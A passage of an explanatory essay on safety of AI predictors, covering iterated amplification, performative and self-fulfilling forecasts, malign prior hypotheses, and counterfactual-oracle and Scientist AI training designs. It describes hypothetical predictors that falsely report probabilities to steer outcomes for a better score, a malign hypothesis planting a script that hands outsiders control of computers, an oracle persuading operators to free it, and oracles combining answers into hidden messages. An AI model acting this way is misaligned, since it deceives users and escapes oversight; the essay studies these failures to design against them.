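# Self-fulfilling predictions and malign priors in agents that learn values through prediction

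## Agents that act by predicting

A predictor is an AI system that outputs forecasts, either as probabilities for future observations or as samples, which are possible observations drawn at random according to those probabilities. Some proposals for safe AI would build only a very capable predictor. People would ask it questions and use the answers to pursue their own aims, without ever telling the system what those aims are. These designs descend from the idea of oracle AI, which *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes as an AI that forecasts the world but pursues no goals of its own.

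Designers like predictors because they need only past observations to learn from. An agent that acts directly in the world also needs a goal, and people have a poor record of writing down goals that stay harmless when a capable system pursues them. But people who read a forecast behave differently afterwards, and in that respect a forecast is an action. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda (2021) note that researchers often call a program's output an action when it changes what the program later observes.

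Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept that a good predictor will model the effects of its own answers, but they want to rule out a system that picks its answers for the sake of those effects. In their design, a safety check can also replace a risky answer with a null prediction, a symbol meaning "no prediction". People must then act without the predictor's help.

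### A document from next month

Suppose a research team keeps its results in a shared document. On 1 March, the team asks a predictor for the full text of the document as it will be on 1 April. The team reads the prediction in an afternoon, checks the arguments, runs the experiment it describes and continues from there. If the prediction is good, the team saves most of a month.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models in much this way. The user gives the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation of the outcome a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher would have done in between. The paper also points out that the model forecasts observations, not facts. This limit applies to the team's question too. The model forecasts what the team's document will contain,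 so if the team would have fooled itself during March, an accurate forecast contains the mistake.

Existing systems can do a modest version of this. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave language models the earlier papers that a new AI paper drew on most, and asked for the new paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how closely its content matched the original. An agent built on GPT-5 averaged 5.86, compared with 4.31 for submitting one of the earlier papers at random and 10 for a paraphrase of the real abstract. Some forecasts came much closer. The agent scored 9 on a September 2025 paper that detects unanswerable questions from a direction in a model's internal activations. It described nearly the same method, although GPT-5's training data ended a year earlier. The test is much easier than the team's question because the earlier papers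 reveal much of the topic, but GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

### Why this is a form of value learning

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of chess, where a won board has utility 1 and a lost board −1. The paper compares several ways to give an agent a goal. A reinforcement learner maximises a reward signal, and a clever enough one may tamper with the sensor that delivers the signal. A utility agent maximises a function that its designers wrote by hand, but such a function is hard to write for an aim like making people happy. A value learner, an idea the paper traces to Daniel Dewey, tries to maximise a true utility function that it does not know and has to learn from what it observes.

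The team's predictor is a value learner only in a loose sense. It holds beliefs about documents, while Everitt and Hutter's agent holds explicit beliefs about which utility function is the true one and chooses actions by them. Still, the team's preferences affect which questions it drops, which results it thinks worth checking, and what it concludes. A system that predicts the team's documents therefore has to learn those preferences, at least as far as they show in the text. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, make the same point about their own training scheme, in which no external objective guides the learning because the goal is implicit in how a person breaks up questions and combines the answers.

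The utility in this setting is therefore unobserved, because the system is meant to serve it but never receives a signal that measures it. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy counts value learning and the delegation of alignment research to AI as different strategies, and a team that asks the system for the team's own future research is doing some of each. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothetical protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which has the more direct aim of learning the user's values and acting on them.

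### Iterated amplification

A predictor of people seems to face a ceiling, since a perfect copy of the team is no better than the team. Paul Christiano's scheme of iterated amplification, or IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), is an attempt to get past it. Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains it with the job of a personal assistant:

1. A person, H, does the job unaided.
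2. A model, A[0], learns to predict what H would do, and so can do the job about as H would, only faster and in many copies.
3. H does the job again with copies of A[0] to help. One copy finds a time for a meeting, another picks lunch, a third balances the budget, and H puts the pieces together.
4. A new model, A[1], learns to predict what H produces with that help. Copies of A[1] then replace copies of A[0], and the cycle repeats.

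Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitative version as training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. Cotra compares the cycle to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a slow search built on a neural network finds better moves than the network alone, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. The gains can compound quickly. One reader of Cotra's summary calculated that if H consults two copies of the model each round, and the starting model is useless, the nth model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people.

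In the running example, the team is H. A first model predicts what the team would write after a month alone. The team reads that text and works for another month, and a second model learns to predict the result, which contains about two months of progress. After twelve rounds, the forecast would ideally be a year ahead of the team. It would also depend on eleven earlier forecasts, and an error in any of them may have affected all the later ones.

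Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers and used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up real research questions. According to Cotra, the scheme also requires that each round of imitation and each round of help preserve the person's aims, and that at least some people can keep improving through delegation without hitting a limit.

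*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* revives the idea for current language models, which would predict what a user would have produced with more time. The essay treats IDA as one way to train them. In a 2019 forum comment, Kosoy sketched a different variant in which the agent can only predict and the unobserved utility is assumed to satisfy lower bounds.

### How a predictor learns, and how to grade it

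Theorists model a learner as having a set of hypotheses, each a complete rule for assigning probabilities to observations. A hypothesis's prior is its weight before any data arrive. Its posterior is its weight afterwards, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the prior times the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened. For example, two hypotheses about the team might have equal prior weight, with one giving an 80 percent chance that the team runs its experiment before writing its introduction and the other giving 20 percent. If the team runs the experiment first, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The learner forecasts by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. A neural network keeps no explicit list of hypotheses, but Bengio and colleagues want to train theirs so that its answers approximate a posterior.

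A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule, for instance, gives the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened, and language models train on the same quantity with its sign reversed. The rule is proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance expects a score of about −0.61 by reporting 70 percent and about −0.76 by reporting 90. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the proof of this property assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. The score also does not measure utility, so a forecast that garbles a joke and one that garbles a safety limit can get the same score.

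Regret is the utility a learner loses, compared with some benchmark, because it had to learn. If a commuter spends three days on a road that takes ten minutes longer before finding the fast one, their regret is thirty minutes compared with a commuter who already knew the way. A regret bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so the learner may still do badly on the one day when it matters most.

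### A forecast that brings itself about

Suppose the team could spend March on approach A, which leads to a sound result, or approach B, which leads to a plausible dead end. The team trusts its predictor so much that 95 times in 100 it takes up whichever approach the forecast favours. A forecast of a 95 percent chance of A would therefore be exactly right, and so would a forecast of a 95 percent chance of B. Both forecasts are self-consistent, or fixed points, because each is still correct after the team has heard it. They have the same expected score and differ only in the utility that the system never observes.

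The predictor in this story has made no mistake. It correctly models both approaches and how the team will respond to any answer. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar case in which a newspaper prints an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that forecast. Given the reader response assumed in the example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once printed. More data about the readers would not single out the forecast that saves the bank.

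The team would not notice anything wrong on 1 April either. It would compare the forecast with its document, find a close match and trust the predictor more. King and Mertens (2023), writing about self-fulfilling prophecies in automated prediction, observe that it is hard to find fault with a true prediction, and even harder when a predictor has made several in a row.

### A wrong hypothesis with a perfect record

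Now suppose that between its monthly questions the team has the predictor forecast each day's notes, and after 200 days two hypotheses still have appreciable weight. One is true. The other is a malign hypothesis, which assigns the same probabilities as the true one on every day except one chosen day. A hypothesis is only a rule, but the rule may contain a description of an agent, and the forecasts may depend on what that agent would choose in order to influence whoever reads them.

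On each of the 200 days, Bayes' rule multiplies both hypotheses' weights by the same number, so the ratio between them does not change. If the malign hypothesis began with twice the weight of the true one, it now has two thirds of the posterior. When the team asks for April's document, a predictor that answers by sampling will return the malign hypothesis's text with probability two thirds. That text may look like the team's own work and include a script that gives an outsider control of the team's computers when run. The team runs the script in March, before the real document differs from the malign hypothesis's prediction and the hypothesis's weight collapses by 1 April.

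Researchers dispute how much prior weight such hypotheses would have, especially under the universal prior, which covers every program that could generate the data. The mechanism requires only that some false hypothesis has high weight at the wrong moment. A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, can occur even when the true hypothesis has all the weight. Grading the system only on forecasts that nobody read would stop rewarding forecasts for making themselves true, but it would not reduce the weight of the malign hypothesis, because that hypothesis also predicts the unread cases correctly.

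The two failures can also combine. If the harmful text is a research plan and the team adopts it, April's document will match the forecast, so the malign hypothesis will keep its record of accurate predictions.

### Harm from reading alone

Kosoy's 2019 comment also mentions "corrupting" predictions, which do damage just by being seen. Kosoy gives no example, but the running example can supply one. Suppose that in March a hostile outsider would have slipped a manipulative message into the shared document, skilful enough to talk a tired reader into something reckless. An accurate forecast reproduces the message, and the team reads it on 1 March. The harm doesn't depend on a false hypothesis or on the forecast fulfilling itself, since the team may delete the file that evening and write something quite different by April. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because it would only copy the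 message more faithfully.

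## How a forecast can make itself true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank whose depositors hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It begins with "a false definition of the situation" (quoted in King and Mertens), which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the definition true.

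King and Mertens recount a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave teachers the names of about a fifth of the children in a school. The researchers told the teachers that a test had picked out these children for rapid intellectual progress, but they had chosen the names at random. Eight months later the named children had gained more in IQ than their classmates, although later reviewers warned against overstating such effects. Crime forecasts can also appear to come true because of how police respond to them. If police send extra patrols to a district with a high forecast, the patrols record more crime there, even when the number of crimes stays the same.

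Other forecasts make themselves false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of medical model. One predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. The other predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies.

Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the event it is about. If a forecaster announces the probability p, the event then happens with probability f(p), where f is called the reaction function. If f is increasing, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and if f is decreasing, a higher forecast makes it less likely. A self-consistent prediction is a value of p for which f(p) = p. Unlike Merton's rumour, it need not start out false. For example, an accurate forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is self-consistent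 because announcing it doesn't affect the sunrise.

### The proofs of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied in separate papers with formal arguments that a correct public forecast is possible in principle (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

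Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters switch to the underdog when they see one. For every point the forecast is above 50, the candidate loses a quarter of a point. If a pollster publishes 60 percent, the candidate gets 57.5 percent and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 58 percent would be correct, because publishing it lowers the candidate's share by two points, to 58.

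Simon's argument that at least one forecast stays correct after publication can be shown on a graph, with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal. The reaction function f starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication. For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

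The proof doesn't show how many such points there are, how to find one, or why a forecaster would announce it. It also assumes a curve without jumps, and people who act on thresholds produce jumps. Suppose a research team holds an outside review whenever a forecast puts the chance of a serious error in its work above one half. The chance is 0.1 with the review and 0.9 without it. Every forecast above one half then leads to a chance of 0.1, and every other forecast leads to 0.9, so no forecast the team hears can be correct.

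Thresholds of this kind are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that provide extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, graduation rates jump at the cut-off.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where developers grade predictors by a loss, a penalty for error. When predictions affect outcomes, "the predictor with the lowest loss" can mean two things. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have had a lower loss on the outcomes that followed its predictions. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is graded on the outcomes its own predictions would cause. Suppose the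 prediction is a single probability, and a forecaster who can't influence the outcome can minimize expected loss only by reporting their true belief. Then the stable predictions are exactly the self-consistent ones.

Developers can check whether a predictor is stable by collecting the outcomes after they deploy it, fitting the best predictor to them, and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the predictor. Optimality is harder to check, since developers cannot tell from the outcomes under one predictor what would have happened under another. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, and that finding the optimum usually requires exploring the whole range of possible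 reactions.

A predictor can lower its loss by matching outcomes as they stand or by changing them so that they are easier to match. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Much of the field prefers the optimum to a stable predictor because its loss is lower. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), for instance, set out to optimise directly in *Outside the Echo Chamber* because stable predictors can do much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, because they want an honest report and optimising directly rewards successful steering.

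### A worked example

Suppose the team asks for the probability that it will abandon its current approach by 1 April. If the forecast is zero, the team will still abandon the approach with probability 0.2. Each additional ten percentage points in the forecast raises that probability by five points, because a pessimistic forecast discourages people. The reaction function is therefore f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the only self-consistent forecast is p = 0.4, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

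The team grades the forecast by squared error. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. When the event has true probability q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared distance between the report and the truth. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which is largest when q is one half. Squared error normally rewards honesty because the forecaster has no influence over the event and can reduce only the first term. A forecaster with influence can reduce the second term as well.

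With 0.2 + 0.5p in place of q, the terms in p² cancel and the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Report p | True probability f(p) | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The best-scoring report is therefore 0. A predictor that maximises its score falsely announces that the team will certainly keep its approach, when the team will abandon it with probability 0.2. Compared with the honest answer of 0.4, this report loses 0.04 through inaccuracy and gains 0.08 because the team has become easier to predict. Whether the false confidence helps the team depends on whether the approach is sound, which the score does not measure.

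The logarithmic rule gives an infinitely bad score to a forecast of zero when the event happens, so it rules out this report. But the best report under that rule is still not honest, because it is about 0.18 and the event then happens with probability about 0.29.

Retraining leads to a different forecast. Suppose many similar teams ask the question every month, and the developers fit each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one. If the first forecast is 0, 20 percent of the teams abandon their approach, so the next forecast is 0.2. The share of teams that abandon their approach then rises to 30 percent, 35 percent and 37.5 percent in the following months, and the forecasts approach 0.4, with the gap halving each month. Each round of retraining treats the previous month's outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't reward a forecast for having lowered that share.

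Hardt (2026) derives the general rule in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose the average outcome equals a fixed part, which the forecast cannot affect, plus β times the forecast. If β lies between −1 and 1, retraining converges to the fixed part divided by 1 − β, which here is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. This limit can be calculated after only two rounds. The forecast moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, so the second change is half the first and β is 0.5. The shortcut fails if the outcome does not respond linearly to the forecast or if the response changes from month to month.

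Some quantities have no upper limit, such as the time people spend watching a video that a platform promotes because of its predicted popularity. For such quantities, β can exceed 1, and the forecasts would then grow without end. Hardt shows that a penalty on large forecasts makes retraining converge again but changes the value it converges to. If the team's developers added the square of the forecast to the loss, retraining would settle at a forecast of about 0.13, although the true probability would then be about 0.27. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for this purpose because they reward false reports even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

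### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like the worked example exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has its only fixed point there and dampens every change in the forecast, yet a different report scores better. Such cases are also typical, because if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

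For squared error the reason takes one line. At a best-scoring report between 0 and 1, a small change in p cannot lower the expected loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The misreport equals the slope times the distance of the report from one half. It disappears only if people do not react to small changes at that point, or if the report happens to be exactly one half.

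With a milder reaction that has the same fixed point, f(p) = 0.32 + 0.2p, the best report is about 0.37 and the true probability is about 0.39, a gap few users would notice. The worked example's slope of one half is the threshold at which the loss curve becomes a straight line and the best report moves to an endpoint. With a steeper constant slope, the best report is always 0 or 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit of L_f·L_G/γ on the gap for scoring rules in general. Here L_f is the largest slope of the reaction function, L_G measures how steeply the rule rewards confidence, and γ measures how sharply it penalizes a misreport. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, the limit is half the slope, or 25 percentage points when the slope is one half. In their simulations, some reaction functions reached the limit at every slope up to one half.

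At steeper slopes the inaccuracy shrinks again, but the forecaster can still steer the outcome. With f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p, the self-consistent answer is still 0.4, but the best-scoring report is 0, after which the event happens with probability 0.04. A user who checked the record would find the forecasts almost exactly right and see no sign that an honest forecast would have made the event ten times as likely. To detect this steering, the user would have to know how often the event happens after other forecasts.

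The same researchers ran a simulation with five possible outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, of which 948 finished in time. They measured the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, where shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.10. The best report was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point. In a quarter of the runs, those distances exceeded 0.14 and 0.21, respectively. The setup applies naturally to the research team, because the same mathematics describes a predictor that shows people one sampled outcome and an audience that reacts to it, but nobody measured how real audiences react. The simulation shows that sizeable errors can arise without a contrived reaction function, but it gives little idea of how large they would be for a particular group of readers.

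For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the gap between the reported probability and the true one arbitrarily small, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the true probability changes with the report. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a rule, in which the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the probability, and prove that any rule this accurate has penalties that vary exponentially. To keep the gap within 0.01 for slopes up to one half, their rule penalizes a small misreport near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. A system trained on this rule might therefore learn very little about probabilities near one half.

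With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small. The error shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the reaction to the forecast. The favorable result for yes-or-no questions therefore does not extend to the team's request for a whole document, because a month's worth of research notes has an astronomical number of possible versions.

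### Finding a stable forecast when people react strongly

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the predictor's influence is weak enough, given the shape of the loss. For a single probability scored by squared error, this happens if the absolute slope of f stays below some constant less than 1. In the outside-review example, where f jumps, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

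When the forecast is a single probability p and the reaction f(p) is continuous, a developer can find a self-consistent forecast by trial and error, because f(p) − p changes sign somewhere between 0 and 1. With many parameters, the search can become intractable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that this happens just past the point where retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge. Beyond that point, finding even an approximately stable predictor is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and they consider an efficient method for that unlikely. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the reaction is linear. They also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that some cases require exponentially many rounds of refitting.

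Randomisation avoids these obstacles, but it has a drawback. Farina and Perdomo let the developer deploy a mixture, which picks one of several predictors at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single predictor would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes that the mixture produced. They prove that a large class of ordinary learning algorithms produces stable mixtures for any reaction function, even one with jumps.

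Farina and Perdomo's later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of deployments needed. That number grows roughly with d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted shortfall from stability. When influence is weak, the developer can average the mixture into one stable predictor. The theorem assumes a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Large neural networks have non-convex losses and billions of parameters, so the result is far from a practical method for training them.

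A mixture of forecasts can also be stable without being informative. In the review example, suppose the predictor announces 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. After 0.50, the team skips the review and the chance of a serious error is 0.9. After 0.51, it holds the review and the chance of a serious error is 0.1. Overall, errors occur half the time, about as often as predicted, and no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower loss on those outcomes. Yet each announcement is wrong by about 40 percentage points, and the team has to act on one announcement at a time.

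Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can efficiently pass a wide range of calibration tests, even when reactions to the forecast change abruptly. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The result settles the question, left open in 1954, of how to find a correct public forecast. However, the tests in the proof respond smoothly to the forecast, so they barely distinguish 0.50 from 0.51, and forecasts that pass may explain none of the variation in what happens.

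### Several self-consistent answers

A reaction steep enough to defeat retraining can also cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose the team asks how likely it is to choose approach A over approach B, and reacts according to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.05)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.95).

The self-consistent answers are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Each matches the probability that results from it, so the squared-error loss from inaccuracy is zero and only the uncertainty term, p(1 − p), remains. This term is 0.25 for the middle answer, about five times the 0.0475 for each of the others. The two extremes score the same, as in the earlier example where B was a dead end.

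Adjusting the scoring rule does not remove this preference. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the rules they designed for yes-or-no questions still favour either the lowest or the highest fixed point. A predictor trained on such a rule would report almost honestly but would still have a strong incentive to choose which honest report came true.

Retraining contains no such incentive, but its starting point still determines which approach the team takes. From a first forecast of 0.51 the forecasts drift up to 0.95, and from 0.49 they drift down to 0.05. The middle forecast is correct whenever it is announced, but retraining moves away from it after the slightest error. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate the audience can run all the retraining rounds inside the simulation instead of in public. A predictor with a good enough model of its readers could likewise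 calculate a self-consistent answer before announcing anything.

Perdomo argues that calibration is too modest a goal because honest answers can differ in their loss. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 to this team is perfectly calibrated but tells it nothing, while a bolder forecast would have a lower loss. In Perdomo's most extreme example, a forecaster passes every calibration test in a very broad class and still has the highest possible loss. But a lower loss is not clearly better for the research team, because the forecast that leads to the dead end also has a lower loss.

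Hubinger and colleagues assume a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can, and never makes an early output worse so that later ones become easier. This assumption rules out a predictor that simplifies the world over many months to improve its future record. It does not obviously rule out the report of zero in the worked example, where the predictor gains from the false report on the same question. Whether it does depends on whether "the best prediction" takes into account the prediction's effect on the event it predicts, which the training methods in the next section address.

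The fixed-point argument concerns what readers can see. A self-fulfilling document comes true because people read it and then produce something that matches it. For this to happen, the document only has to seem plausible and finished to them, and read like something they would have written. A sound proof can meet that condition, and so can a proof with a flaw that none of the readers can find.

Checking narrows the set of documents that can fulfil themselves. If the team runs an experiment described in the forecast and gets a different result, April's document will include the difference. The remaining errors are those the team cannot detect within the month, and a predictor more capable than the team could produce more of them. The argument does not establish that documents with such errors are common among the self-consistent ones, or that a predictor would choose them deliberately.

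## Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

In the worked example, the false report of zero scored best because the team read it and reacted, which helped produce the outcome that the developers graded. A predictor cannot raise its score this way if nobody acts on its forecast until the grading is over. Several designs rely on this, assuming that steering results from how developers grade predictors and that changing the grading can remove it, however capable the predictor is and however well it models its readers.

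### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest reward. Such a system would give that answer if it were rewarded in the ordinary way.

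Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle has the same abilities but can earn a reward only during what they call an erasure, when the operators hide an answer from everyone. Erasures happen occasionally and at random.

Suppose the research team again asks for the probability that it will abandon its approach by 1 April. A forecast of p still leads to a true probability of 0.2 + 0.5p. If the team hears no forecast at all, let the probability be 0.3. One episode then runs as follows:

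1. On 1 March the oracle outputs a number, o.
2. A random draw, which the oracle cannot influence, produces an erasure with probability one in ten.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then does the team read o.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. The team works through March without a forecast, and on 1 April an automatic grader checks what happened and scores o by squared error.

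The oracle's expected loss is

0.1 × [(o − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7].

The last term, the uncertainty of the event, is constant in an erased month, because the team's behaviour cannot depend on a number it never saw. Reporting zero now has an expected loss of 0.30, while honestly reporting 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21. A message that would persuade the team to release the system does no better than the honest report. The team reads the message 90% of the time, but the reward is then zero whatever the team does. The other 10% of the time, nobody reads it. Even a perfect model of how to manipulate the team would therefore not help the oracle raise its score.

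The argument holds only if the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, the automatic grader resists tampering, and the grader can settle the question after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, a question that is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

Erasures also make training slow and leave operators without some forecasts. A team that asks one question a month would get a graded answer about once every ten months, and would have to do without the forecast in those months. Two later proposals loosen the design. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong replied to a question from Paul Christiano by arguing that a plain sequence predictor can keep the counterfactual property without any reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines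 erasures to the model that the system plans with, so the operators never have to withhold a real answer.

A subtler problem is that an oracle may end up predicting the effects of another oracle's forecast. If the team responds to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer is a forecast of what the team will do after reading the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid the repeat question. But the same problem arises if many organisations publish forecasts from their own oracles. If ten oracles each have an independent one-in-ten chance of erasure, all ten answers are erased together only once in ten billion rounds on average. Unless the operators used a single random draw to decide all the erasures, each oracle would learn from outcomes that the others' forecasts could have influenced.

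Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a short list that the designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Its reward depends on what happens after people read the answer, so self-fulfilling answers remain possible. The design suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The team's choice between approaches A and B isn't such a question, because the team usually adopts whichever approach the oracle names. Splitting a long answer between several oracles is also risky. Two five-bit answers that are harmless alone can combine into a dangerous ten-bit message, and both oracles could gain from it if the operators read both answers before grading either. A research document needs far more than ten bits, so this design can't answer the team's main question.

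### Learning from a fixed record

Like an erased answer, a forecast of an event that is already over cannot affect the outcome, because nobody can have acted on it. Bengio and colleagues rely on this throughout training in their Scientist AI design, where the predictor learns only from a dataset that is complete before training begins.

However, a fixed dataset doesn't determine whether a predictor will account for the effects of its own answers. One predictor might forecast what happens if nobody reads its answer, while another might forecast what happens once people have read it. They agree on old data, since nobody read either answer, and differ only after deployment. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that blindness to the effects of one's own predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they induce it. Bengio and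 colleagues therefore specify much more than the dataset.

The method starts with how the data represent what people say. Each record is either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a statement that somebody said something. A Flat Earth website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data as a fact about what the website contained in 2025. The claim's truth is a separate variable, which the training must include as a possible explanation of why the claim appeared. The data are represented this way because of a worry that a system trained to continue human text may pick up human goals along with human style, whereas a system trained to explain the text would treat those goals as facts about the writers.

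The distinction would also help the research team, because an ordinary forecast of the team's document would repeat the team's mistakes. The team could ask how likely it is to write down a certain theorem and, separately, how likely that theorem is to be true.

The predictor also has to treat its own deployed answers as interventions, meaning values set from outside the model. Suppose it announces a 90 percent chance that the team will abandon its approach. An onlooker might conclude both that the announcement will discourage the team and that the predictor's data already contained signs of trouble. A predictor that treats the announcement as an intervention draws only the first conclusion, so the announcement changes its estimates of the future but not of the past. People can then ask how likely the team would be to abandon its approach if the announcement were 10 percent, 20 percent and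 so on, and the answers trace out the reaction function.

No part of training may depend on the effects of the predictor's deployed answers. This applies to the loss, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. Training can penalise the predictor when its forecasts differ from the Bayesian posterior, but never for the future that those forecasts bring about.

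Ordinary code outside the predictor selects a self-consistent prediction to release. If there are several, the code selects one by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If there are none, it can release the prediction that comes closest to being self-consistent.

The code would find three self-consistent answers to the question about A and B (0.05, 0.5 and 0.95). A program that people can read would then choose among them, which is an improvement over leaving the choice to a network's weights. But most of the criteria that Bengio and colleagues list concern fit to the data, calibration, results on fixed tests or predicted harm. None of these distinguishes a sound result from a plausible dead end unless the designers have named dead ends as a harm and the predictor can recognise one.

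### What invariance rules out

Bengio and colleagues also state the ban mathematically. They consider reshufflings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if, for any such reshuffling, it treats a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. Such training cannot favour a predictor for bringing about one future over another that was equally probable beforehand. They prove that these reshufflings leave the exact posterior unchanged, so they would also leave a perfectly trained predictor unchanged.

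Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at each turn. If the predictor announces a probability between one quarter and three quarters that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore push the number towards 10 from either side, and every probability it announced would still be correct. Invariance rules this out, because a pull to the right at 4 requires an equal pull to the left at −4. It does not rule out a predictor that always pulls the number back to zero, since that behaviour is symmetric about zero. The protection depends on how many symmetries a situation has. They don't analyse this for realistic cases, and they concede that invariant training would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

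### The 2026 safety bound

Training with no signal from consequences might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

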